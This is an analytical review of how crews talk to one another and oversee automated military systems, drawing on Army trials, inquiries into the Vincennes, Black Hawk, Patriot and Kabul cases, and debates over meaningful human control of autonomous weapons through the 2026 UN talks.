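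The soldiers thought even less of the robots, which they rated on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. Operators gave them an average of 1.57 for trustworthiness and 1.43 for autonomous capability, while gunners gave them 3.50 and 2.00. The operators' average and spread for autonomous capability match six scores of 1 and one score of 4. The printed averages also imply seven sets of answers from operators and six from gunners, but only eight soldiers trained for the two roles, so some probably answered more than once or changed seats.

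Soldiers chose to do many tasks by hand and were slow to take up the new technology, even after substantial training. This was partly because the robots had technical faults and a safety limit kept their speed down when they drove themselves. In after-action reviews, the soldiers also said they were unsure how far they could rely on the systems, and the displays often did not show what had gone wrong.

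Skitka's students, by contrast, relied too much on an aid that was usually right and failed without obvious signs. The soldiers' machines were new and failed visibly, so the Army trials provide little evidence about crews who have come to depend on a machine. The people in both trials were also doing much of the work themselves while they talked. At Fort Benning, for example, the crews aimed the gun by remote control throughout because the feature that turned it towards a target automatically worked only in the simulator.

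At Fort Carson, the gunners thought poorly of the robots' ability to drive themselves, although they had not used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the gunners may have picked up this view from the operators sitting with them. If so, the gunners' ratings partly repeated the operators' opinion. That opinion was probably sound, but crew talk could spread unfounded confidence in the same way.

#### Words for seeing and hearing

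Brewer and colleagues also analysed transcripts of four gunnery runs with software that sorts words into categories. Perception words, such as "look", "heard" and "saw", made up about 6 to 8 per cent of the talk in most runs, compared with about 2.7 per cent in ordinary writing and conversation. The run with the lowest score had the smallest share, at about 4 per cent. Brewer and colleagues suggest that such words may be a useful sign of how well a team is working.

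Four transcripts cannot establish a link between perception words and performance. Even if there were none, the lowest-scoring of four runs would have the smallest share of perception words one time in four. If the link is real, poor performance could be the cause, because a crew that can't find its target has less to report seeing. The paper calls the worst run "run 3", although crew 3 had the best score of all, so the run numbers evidently do not match the crew numbers, and readers cannot match each crew's score to its percentage.

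The word counts also don't separate useful remarks from empty ones. "I see him" and "I don't see him" contain the same perception word. Checking a machine depends on whether somebody reports seeing something that contradicts the screen, and whether anyone acts on it.

#### Claims of trust

The Army has described some of this research more confidently than the results allow. A U.S. Army press release on a simulator study with cadets at West Point, the Army's officer academy, begins by saying that crews and artificial agents "demonstrated trust and cohesion". The research report, Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues' *Team Trust Metrics—Wingman Simulation Study* (2020), calls the work exploratory and says its purpose was to find measures of trust and cohesion that might be relevant. A study designed to find out how to measure trust is weak evidence that the crews had it. Ralph Brewer, one of the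 researchers, also played the vehicle commander, so the cadets were talking to someone who knew the system far better than an ordinary commander would.

The Army is considering larger crews than the four-person crews that Baker recorded. *Interaction Metrics and Models for Next Generation Combat Vehicle Concepts* (Huang, Cooke and colleagues, 2020) describes a concept with seven people in one vehicle: two for that vehicle, two for each of two robots, and a seventh who might command. Two such groups would form a platoon. Seven people make 21 possible pairs, compared with six in a crew of four, so a commander could not follow every conversation. Huang and colleagues had no experienced crews to observe, so they interviewed two Army majors about combat vehicles. The paper's proposed measures of teamwork still needed testing.

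### Ships controlled from shore

Like the robot crews, people who supervise ships from a control centre on land rely on screens for nearly everything they know about the vessel. Josten reviewed 51 publications from 2010 to 2025 on how such teams think together. Researchers have shifted from studying what each person knows to studying how people and equipment interact. Josten concludes that shared and distributed awareness are central to safe remote operation. He also calls for studies that follow real operations over time and test changes to them, so the maritime evidence has much the same gap as the Army's.

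Josten points to a more promising measure than word counts. Some researchers record how much mission-critical information passes between teammates, and report that this correlates strongly with awareness at the time and with mission success. To apply the measure to the Fort Carson recordings, researchers would list what each gunner needed to know in each engagement and check whether and when that information arrived. A correlation would leave the same doubt about cause and effect as the chat counts in the vehicle task, but the measure would pick out the remarks that could have made a difference.

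He also notes that one operator may read an ambiguous radar signal as an immediate threat while another sees an uncertainty the crew can manage, and that discussing this difference openly can reduce bias. A control centre that assigns each operator a different ship needs fewer staff, but may leave nobody in a position to disagree with an operator's reading.

### Pictures shared across a force

Armed forces now use software to share situational displays among far more people than one crew. In the Army's Next Generation Command and Control project, a program manager at the defence company Anduril told Breaking Defense (2026) that a "node" on the network might be a command post, a fixed operations centre, a user's display in a vehicle or a device worn by a soldier. The manager, who was describing his own company's product, also said that the network finds the best available path for data so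 that units can keep fighting when their usual communications are limited.

In an account of its Project Dynamis, the U.S. Marine Corps reports that Marines sent rockets' flight paths digitally to Marine, Navy and Army systems, with the help of AI. It says this cut the time needed for airspace deconfliction (making sure that a rocket and an aircraft will not be in the same place at once) by up to 80 per cent.

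An improvement of that kind is believable, because a display conveys a flight path better than a voice does. But "up to" describes the best case, and the claim comes from the people who built and used the system in exercises. In that best case, a ten-minute task would take two. Whether the eight minutes saved are pure gain depends on what people had been doing in them. Little is lost if they were reading out coordinates, but if a controller sometimes noticed that a helicopter had changed its route since the plan was made, the faster method needs another way to catch such changes.

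The best-known platform of this type is the Maven Smart System, from the American company Palantir. It puts satellite images, drone video and other reports on one map, uses AI to pick out possible targets, and lets staff pass them on for a decision. NATO announced in 2025 that it had acquired a version for its operational headquarters. In 2024 CSET, the Georgetown policy centre, reported that about 20 people in the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps could use the system to match the output of a targeting cell that had employed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

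That comparison is between exercises and a war, and it measures how much work people got through, not how many of the targets were correct. It also does not show what the other 1,980 or so people had been doing. Many of them must have been moving information between systems that could not exchange it, and making mistakes in the process. Others could presumably have heard a colleague describe a target and objected that the building was a clinic. A headquarters that wants to cut the first group and keep the second has to know who was in each, and it cannot learn that from a count of staff.

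## Investigations of mistaken shootdowns and strikes

Accident investigators work backwards from a fatal mistake, often using recordings of radar data and radio traffic, whereas researchers can watch crews for weeks without seeing one. Official inquiries into three air-defence cases and one drone strike give enough detail to compare what people saw with what they told each other.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

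On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down an Iranian airliner that had just taken off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, killing about 290 people. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). His team reconstructed the seven-minute flight from tapes of the ship's Aegis system, which links its radar, displays and weapons.

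Captain Will Rogers and his senior officers sat in front of four large screens that showed each track's position, identity, course and speed. The screens could not show altitude as it changed, so somebody had to read the figures on an individual console to find out whether an aircraft was climbing.

Aegis tracked the airliner correctly as it climbed, but the crew had to identify it. An operator first labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", following standing instructions for tracks from Iran. The identification supervisor then noticed a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code appeared on a separate indicator that picked up replies from one chosen area, and he had left it set to Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The fault was therefore not only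 the crew's, because the equipment made it easy to attach another aircraft's reply to the airliner.

The supervisor mistakenly announced a possible F-14 over an internal voice circuit, and another operator then added the tag "F-14" to the large shared screen. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it. Shortly before the launch, crew members heard reports that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the tapes show that it never descended.

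Several people had information that could have helped. The tactical information coordinator, who made most of the reports that the aircraft was descending, had queried it again after the F-14 announcement and received only a code that any aircraft can send. The inquiry's timeline doesn't record him telling anyone. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed on the reports of a descent without checking the console in front of him. He later explained that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". On USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two crew members thought the aircraft was a flight carrying pilgrims, and their captain judged it no threat. The timeline shows no message telling the Vincennes of either view.

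Fogarty blamed stress, fixation on the task and an unconscious tendency to fit the data to an expected attack. He found no negligence. He also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone.

Rogers's superiors disagreed about how much the false reports that the aircraft was descending mattered. General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command, thought the last report may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

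The ship's data give Crowe some support. The coordinator remembered first reporting a descent when the aircraft was 11 nautical miles away. The aircraft was 10 miles away when the first missile launched, 17 seconds after Rogers turned the firing key. At 385 knots it covered a mile in about nine seconds, so it was nearly 12 miles away when he turned the key. On those figures, the coordinator's first report came too late to affect the decision. But the adviser and others remembered hearing about a descent earlier, so the order of events remains uncertain.

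Fogarty also suggested that the coordinator may have called out only ranges, which others took for altitudes. This is plausible because the aircraft was at about 12,400 feet when it was 12 miles away, so anyone who heard "twelve, eleven, ten" could have thought it was losing 1,000 feet per mile. Crist says the coordinator reported that rate of descent. But the coordinator testified that he had reported a falling altitude.

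Fogarty recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large screens. Crowe supported a similar change and wanted a senior officer to confirm important reports, particularly any that changed the situation just before firing. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised modified displays and psychological testing of operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. No Navy officer or sailor was to be disciplined.

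### Two Black Hawks over Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two U.S. Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. Congress later asked its audit office, the GAO, to review the Air Force's investigation, and the GAO reported its findings in *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997).

The F-15 pilots saw two unidentified contacts on their radar. The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft controlling flights in the area, knew that Black Hawks were there, but the pilots did not.

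No automated system classified the helicopters as hostile. The pilots said they had queried the contacts electronically but could not identify them. The president of the Air Force's investigation board attributed this to an incorrect code used by the helicopters, but GAO concluded that he was mistaken. Whatever the cause, the pilots could conclude from a missing reply only that the contacts were unidentified.

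They reported this to the AWACS twice. Each then flew past the helicopters once, probably too fast and too far away to see their markings, and the lead pilot identified the helicopters as Iraqi Hinds. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), U.S. Army officer Scott Snook writes that the lead pilot then asked his wingman to confirm the identification, and the wingman answered "Tally two". He meant that he could see two helicopters, but the lead pilot took it as agreement that they were Hinds.

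People did speak several times, but the AWACS crew did not tell the pilots about the Black Hawks, and the wingman did not say that he couldn't identify the helicopters. The pilots also did not report the contacts to the Airborne Command Element, a command post aboard the AWACS with the authority to stop the engagement. The board concluded that the command element already knew about the interception. If so, its failure to intervene also matters.

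The board blamed a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from the task force's headquarters and a failure to integrate the Army's helicopters with Air Force operations, and ended with mistakes by the AWACS crew and the two pilots.

#### Drift or poor discipline?

Snook's explanation is organisational. Groups gradually replace written procedures with habits that suit their own work, which he calls practical drift. These habits do little harm while the groups rarely depend on each other. But when the groups suddenly have to rely on each other, each still expects the others to follow the written rules. If Snook is right, different pilots and controllers might well have made the same mistakes.

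GAO collected evidence for a competing explanation that places more responsibility on the pilots. Officials from the operation said that F-15 pilots lacked mission discipline at the time and that these two had no reason to hurry. About a week earlier, the director of air operations had reminded fighter pilots that they must report to the command element, because other F-15 pilots had at first ignored its order to break off an interception. This reminder makes slow drift a weaker excuse for breaking the rule.

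However, a representative of the board told GAO that contacting the command element "may not have been common practice", which fits Snook's account. If practical drift was to blame, most F-15 pilots would have skipped the report on an ordinary day, whereas most others would have made it if these pilots were unusually careless. The shootdown alone cannot show which explanation is right, but records of earlier interceptions could help.

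One correction was to add the Black Hawks' flight times to the daily list of missions. F-15 pilots would then know that friendly helicopters were in the area even if nobody on the AWACS mentioned them, although they would still have to match that information to a radar contact.

### The Patriot shootdowns

In 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F-18. The U.S. Army acknowledges that three airmen died. The main public account by an official panel is a short summary of a classified report by the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Department of Defense.

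Patriot's software had classified one aircraft as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The units had been sent to stop ballistic missiles and were allowed to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. Both aircraft were therefore misidentified as threats that the crews expected and had permission to shoot.

The two cases differ in how battalion headquarters communicated with the batteries. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado found that the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew had only indirect contact with battalion headquarters. Nobody with a wider view of the airspace corrected the label in time. Before the F-18 was shot down, Hawley recounts, battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring launchers to "ready".

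The common claim that Patriot crews had little time or reason to question the computer describes the Tornado case well but the F-18 case less well, because commanders in the F-18 case had already made time for a check and lost it through an ambiguous order.

The Defense Science Board blamed Patriot's friendly fire on three shortcomings. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Different air-defence systems did not share a reliable picture, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, and its operators were trained to trust the software. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened some of the officers' skills in tracking other aircraft.

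The board recommended giving operators more control, but a crew cut off from headquarters would still have little information beyond the label on the screen. The board also warned that it often had too little data to establish the exact causes, so its list may not fully explain either shootdown.

### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a white car in Kabul, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. A suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members at the city's airport three days earlier, and the military expected another attack. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, presented the findings of his review that November.

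The strike team had watched the car on live video for about eight hours. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The team mistook his ordinary stops and the containers he loaded into the car for bombing preparations. Said's public findings attribute the mistake to how people interpreted the video and other intelligence, not to a label produced by software.

The military did not publish a full record of the team's conversations. Said found breakdowns in communication, along with confirmation bias, the tendency to fit new evidence to an existing belief. When his investigators later reviewed the video, they saw a child in footage from about two minutes before the launch. The team had missed the child, which Said stressed was easy to do in real time.

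He found no violation of law. He recommended measures against confirmation bias, and better information sharing and checks for civilians. One proposal was to have someone alongside the strike team question its assumptions. This role resembles a dedicated checker, which Skitka's crew experiment did not test. The Kabul case shows why someone would want such a checker, but it does not show whether one would work.

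The strike is a useful comparison because the team had hours rather than seconds to decide, and had no automatic label to defer to. People can watch the same pictures together for most of a day and still settle on a wrong interpretation.

### Would a better screen have helped?

Most of these failures suggest both a change to the display and something a person could have said. The suggestions below are inferences from the findings, and each has a weakness.

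| Case | Change to the display | Remark that might have helped | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Show altitude on the large screen | "It's climbing" | Rogers might have fired at any unidentified aircraft that kept approaching |
| Black Hawks | Show friendly helicopters to the F-15 pilots | "There are Black Hawks in your area" | Somebody had to link the helicopters to the radar contacts |
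| Tornado | Add tracks from other air-defence systems | "That could be one of ours coming home" | The crew had a poor link to anyone who might know |
| Kabul | Put the video and other intelligence side by side | "What else could be in those containers?" | The whole team might have shared the same assumption |

In the Vincennes and Black Hawk cases, somebody nearby had the missing fact, so either a shared display or a conversation could have delivered it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed a connection to the outside before talking could help much. In Kabul, the team had to reconsider what it was looking at, and a display can help less with that.

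### Early accounts and recent allegations

The first official account of a mistaken attack can be wrong, partly because it may repeat what the crew believed. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's first statements with Fogarty's findings. Crowe had said that the airliner was diving and outside its air corridor, but it was climbing and inside the corridor. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the Kabul strike "righteous", but the military admitted its mistake less than three weeks later.

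Claims about AI-supported targeting deserve similar caution. In 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. Unnamed intelligence officers told the magazine that people sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target before approving it. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. The allegations are serious, but neither they nor the denial came from an inquiry into a particular strike.

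The same distinction applies to strikes in 2025 and 2026. A force's use of AI targeting software during a campaign doesn't show that the software contributed to a given mistake. An inquiry would need records of what the software proposed, what appeared on each screen, who approved the target and what objections anyone raised. Without those records, it could not tell whether the mistake came from a false label, an out-of-date map or people ignoring a correct warning.

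### Eighteen per cent or one in 20,500?

Case reports show how a failure can unfold. The Vincennes tapes, for example, show that a console can display a correct track while people act on a false report about it. One well-documented case is enough to prove this can happen, but it can't show how often it happens or how often people prevent it by talking to each other.

The Patriot's rate of attacks on friendly aircraft can be calculated per engagement or per flight. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported that 18 per cent of Patriot engagements were attacks on friendly aircraft. This matches two friendly aircraft out of 11 engagements, where the other nine are the missile engagements counted by the Defense Science Board. The board also counted about 41,000 coalition flights, or 20,500 for each shootdown. Both calculations are correct, but neither shows how often a crew saw a false label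 and held fire, which is needed to judge whether the people were a useful safeguard.

Looking only at failures can make a helpful habit look harmful. In a hypothetical example, crews meet 1,000 false labels, discuss 800 and stay silent about 200. If they wrongly fire in 5 per cent of the cases they discuss and 10 per cent of the others, 40 shootdowns follow discussion and 20 follow silence. Investigators would find that crews had talked before two-thirds of the shootdowns, although talking had halved the risk.

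Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were at the time. Fogarty's team could examine the tapes second by second, while Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and he was also running a gun battle. Once investigators know that the aircraft was an airliner, "possible COMAIR" stands out among dozens of other remarks, but it would have looked like a distraction if the aircraft had been an F-14.

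Memory is also unreliable. Several crew members recalled an altitude of about 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one of these memories to the altitude of the airliner as it fell towards the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit. His list of recorded circuits doesn't include the internal ones on which the crew discussed the F-14 and the descent, so what they said there is known largely from testimony. His team also couldn't recover what Rogers and his closest advisers had done at their consoles, so they knew what information was available to the captain but not everything he looked at.

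Researchers would need comparable records of encounters that ended safely to learn how often conversation among the crew helps. Some records exist. USS Halsey warned away a potentially threatening Iranian F-14 the day before the airliner was shot down, and the exhibits to Fogarty's report include an analysis of challenges and warnings to aircraft over the previous month. If researchers also had recordings of the crews' conversations, they could compare how often people questioned an identification in encounters with and without shots fired.

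## What meaningful human control over weapons is taken to require

People who call for meaningful human control want more than a person firing the weapon, though they disagree about how much more. Captain Rogers turned the firing key on the Vincennes himself, so in the plainest sense a person controlled the attack on Iran Air 655. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) traces the phrase to a 2013 paper on British policy by Article 36, a London organisation that campaigns on weapons. Article 36 set three conditions. Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, including why a particular object was suggested as a target. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

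Some writers treat meaningful human control as a design principle that helps armed forces obey the existing laws of war. Others want it to be a new rule alongside distinction (telling combatants from civilians) and proportionality (weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage). A weapon that obeyed every existing rule with nobody supervising it would be lawful on the first view but unlawful on the second.

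### Enough information to judge an attack

Horowitz and Scharre explain "meaningful" by what it excludes. Someone sits in a room and presses a button whenever a bulb lights up, and each press fires a weapon. A human fires it, but without knowing anything about the target. From this case and a survey of how armed forces already fight, they derive three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
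- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful.
- Proper design, testing and training give them effective control over the weapon.

Horowitz and Scharre argue that a usable definition can't outlaw weapons that nobody objects to. A pilot firing at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and may have only seconds to decide. At least 30 countries had defensive systems that could fire at incoming missiles, rockets or planes without a person pressing a button for each target. Horowitz and Scharre count these systems as controlled because people set the rules of engagement, switch them on, watch them and can switch them off.

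This is a good test of what governments will accept, but a weaker one of what they should accept. Horowitz and Scharre write that such systems have existed for decades without raising significant questions about their legality or appropriateness. But in a footnote they cite the 2003 Patriot shootdowns as a real example of an "accountability gap", in which a weapon hits the wrong target and nobody is held responsible.

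The standard for information also has a weakness, because it depends on what operators know about the target. An officer who reads "hostile" on a screen may seem to have all the information needed to judge an attack lawful. The standard leaves the question of whether that label is reliable to the third component, testing and training.

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, written for diplomats in Geneva, Roff and Moyes (2016) call for technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent, and for users who understand the outcome they seek, the weapon and the setting. They also want somebody to be able to act in time and somebody to answer for the result. Armed forces have to meet these conditions through design and training before a war, during attacks, and through accountability afterwards.

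Roff and Moyes interpret the condition of timely intervention broadly. They allow "timely" to mean anything from picoseconds to days, and they accept intervention by another system or process as well as by a person.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions puts duties of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Roff and Moyes infer that a person has to exercise judgement over each attack, at the tactical level. In their view, approving a campaign does not give a general control over the attacks within it, and a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a human order.

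How many judgements a commander must make depends on what counts as one attack. Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy any enemy radar it finds in a valley over six hours, and it destroys four, several kilometres apart. A single judgement at the start is enough if this counts as one attack, but the commander has to judge each strike if it counts as four. Roff and Moyes admit that the law does not settle how far apart the targets of one attack may be in space or time. They want an explicit requirement of human control partly to stop the word "attack" from taking on a broader meaning as weapons gain range and endurance.

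### Sharkey's five levels

*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, which Noel Sharkey wrote as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), ranks forms of control by how much deliberation they allow. ICRAC is an association of academics and other experts concerned about robotic weapons. Sharkey bases the ranking on psychology. When people think quickly and automatically, they jump to conclusions, favour whatever suggestion they have just been offered and ignore missing evidence. They can mistake people loading rakes onto a truck for people loading rifles. Slower deliberation can correct such mistakes, but it needs time and attention, and stress easily disrupts it.

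| Level | What the person does | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberates about the target before every attack, with full awareness of the area | Ideal |
| 2 | Chooses among targets that a program suggests | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | Approves or rejects a target that a program has selected | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Has a short time to veto the program's attack | Unacceptable |
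| 5 | Takes no part in selecting or attacking the target | Unacceptable |

Patriot's semi-automatic mode corresponds to level 3 and its automatic mode to level 4, so neither would qualify as meaningful human control. Sharkey objects to level 4 partly on legal grounds. If an attack goes ahead unless somebody intervenes, doubt about a target no longer protects civilians as the law requires.

Sharkey argues against level 3 by citing Mary Cummings's experiment on an interface for directing Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators using this kind of control were significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong, which is good evidence of automation bias. But the case for banning level 3 also depends on what happens when the computer is right, and Skitka's students did better overall with their fallible aid than without it. Sharkey could reply that killing the wrong people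 is far worse than missing a target. That is persuasive for an attack on a suspected militant, but less so for a battery defending a city, where failing to intercept a missile may also kill civilians.

Sharkey's conditions for meaningful control follow level 1 closely. A commander or operator should have "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" when starting a specific attack, and be able to perceive and react to changes since the attack was planned. They should take an active mental part in the attack, have enough time to deliberate about the target and the likely harm, and have a means of stopping the attack quickly.

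Horowitz and Scharre object that soldiers have fought without perfect awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown stone. They are right if the requirement is read literally. Replacing "full" with "adequate", the word Article 36 used, would answer much of the objection while still requiring somebody to know more than a label. The demand for a way to stop the attack is harder to defend, because it would rule out many ordinary shells and bombs.

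### Different rules for different missions

The lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini seek a middle way between these positions in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). They use Sharkey's levels but don't apply one level to every weapon. In their view, a person in control must catch malfunctions, be someone others can hold responsible, and ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about life and death. "If-then" rules would set the level of control needed for this, based on the weapon, its mission and its surroundings. The higher levels would be the default, but states could agree on exceptions, such as supervision with a veto for a system that only shoots down incoming projectiles.

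Such rules would let most existing missile defences operate with less human control without allowing the same for a drone that targets people. Their weakness is that somebody has to classify the mission in advance. The Patriot units of 2003 were assigned to missile defence, and a rule that permits less human control against missiles gives aircrew the least protection when the software mistakes their jet for a missile.

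### Control that nobody exercises alone

Philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven do not require anyone to operate the weapon at all. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they adapt a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, on which people control their actions if those actions respond to reasons and are properly their own. For machines this becomes two conditions:

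- **Tracking.** The system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** At least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for its effects.

A commander may want a battery to spare friendly aircraft. If the software fires at a returning jet because its flight path resembles a missile's, the system has failed to track the commander's reason, even if an operator pressed the button. Tracing also fails, even with an operator at the console, if the engineers knew about the weakness but had no reason to expect the blame, and nobody responsible for using the battery knew about it.

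The account explains well why a button is not enough for meaningful human control, but it is hard to turn into an inspection. The commander, the engineers and the public may have conflicting reasons, and somebody has to decide which reasons the system should track. Tracking also concerns how the system would behave in situations it has not yet encountered, so good test results cannot fully establish it.

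Merel Ekelhof, who studied military targeting, argues in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the debate focuses too much on the last person to act before a strike. In a planned air strike, staff develop the target, lawyers review it, a commander approves it, planners choose the weapon and a pilot releases it. The pilot may know little beyond the coordinates. It is misleading to ask whether the pilot alone has meaningful control, because the armed force exercises control through the whole process.

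Ekelhof's description is convincing for planned strikes, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants a minimum standard, because an organisation can always point to a person somewhere in the process. Roff and Moyes deny that this is enough. As they read the law, an order from higher up cannot replace judgement about the particular attack. Ekelhof's description also fits less well when a battery has seconds to respond to something that no planner had listed.

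### One operator, a commander or an organisation

The accounts locate control in quite different places, which affects what they imply about people talking to each other.

| Account | Who has control | Communication among people |
|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | A commander who judges each attack, within a wider system of design and accountability | Accurate information has to reach the user, by whatever route |
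| Horowitz and Scharre | Several people, each responsible for a part of the decision | People may rely on one another's decisions, but not blindly |
| Sharkey | One commander or operator | Not a condition |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | The person supervising the weapon, under rules that states agree | Not a condition |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | People anywhere in the chain of design and use | Not a condition |
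| Ekelhof | The military organisation | Needed to pass work from one stage to the next |

Sharkey's conditions require one person to understand the whole situation, so crew members who each hold part of the knowledge need to talk to each other. None of the sources discussed here makes conversation a requirement in its own right. A display could give that person some of the information, but colleagues would have to supply the rest.

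Horowitz and Scharre's division of responsibility is easier to satisfy but also easier to abuse, because they say that nobody in the chain needs complete information. One person could know that the classifier confuses jets with missiles and another that a jet is due, and both could do their jobs properly without anyone putting the two facts together. Horowitz and Scharre's warning against blind trust suggests that somebody should ask, but they don't say who.

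### Why some governments prefer other words

The U.S. Department of Defense avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". Both versions of its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 (issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023), require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz and Scharre list the supporting measures in the 2012 version, which include realistic testing, interfaces that trained operators can understand, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and limits on how long a system may run. The directive also exempts some supervised systems, notably those that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, from the senior-level review that other autonomous weapons need.

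The United States gave its reasons in a 2018 working paper for the talks in Geneva. The right amount of human judgement differs between weapons and even between the functions of one weapon, so no fixed level would suit them all. More manual control can also mean less control over the result. A bomb that steers itself is more likely to hit the vehicle the commander chose than one a pilot aims by eye. This is a serious objection to any definition that measures control by how much a person operates the weapon by hand. But "appropriate" sets no minimum and lets the department decide what level suits its own weapons. A commander might exercise the judgement hours before an attack, when sending the weapon out.

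Russia accepts the term "control" but does not accept an international standard for it. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate calls human control an important element in complying with the law of war. But he says that states should decide on its forms and methods for themselves, and that he sees no convincing case for new restrictions.

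Türkiye took a similar position a few days earlier. According to another automatic United Nations transcript, its delegate said that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Austria, by contrast, told the preparatory meeting that humans must always remain in control and that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. In the drafting debate, according to a United Nations transcript, another delegation wanted to keep human control in the text because without it nobody could determine who was legally responsible for a violation.

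Most of these governments could endorse a statement that human control matters, but they disagree about whether the requirement adds anything to existing law and who decides when control is missing.

### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement"

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. From 2024 to 2026 a group of governmental experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, drafted elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports that in September 2025 delegations were still debating what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" meant.

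The phrase stayed in the draft of 18 December 2025. According to the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), such judgement and control "is needed" so that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. The draft then lists five measures that states should take:

- operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements;
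- prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention;
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable itself;
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Elsewhere the draft calls for understandable interfaces, training and measures against automation bias. It contains nothing about how people in the chain of command should share information or raise doubts.

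The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wanted to keep the detail in paragraph 36 of the July 2026 draft, which dealt with human control. But its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objected that the draft did not ban autonomous weapons from targeting people and no longer limited them to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and warships. A tank remains a military target, but a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the time of the strike.

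The word order then changed, and the American and Turkish delegates' statements in September both refer to "control and human judgment". Read literally, this phrase might allow the control to be a machine's. Probably few delegates intended that, but an instrument meant to require human control could easily state it. On 1 September, in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged delegates to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". "Meaningful" had already been dropped, and the programme published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a discussion held the same day on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

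The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, but governments described it differently at the preparatory meeting the following week. The United States called its explanation of control and human judgement a critical advance. Italy said that people could exercise control and judgement "directly or indirectly". Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. Panama said the report lacked practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. The subjects France listed as still missing included limits on how a system can change its own mission parameters. Türkiye had mentioned a subparagraph on mission parameters only hours before the adoption, so delegates may have cut or weakened it that evening.

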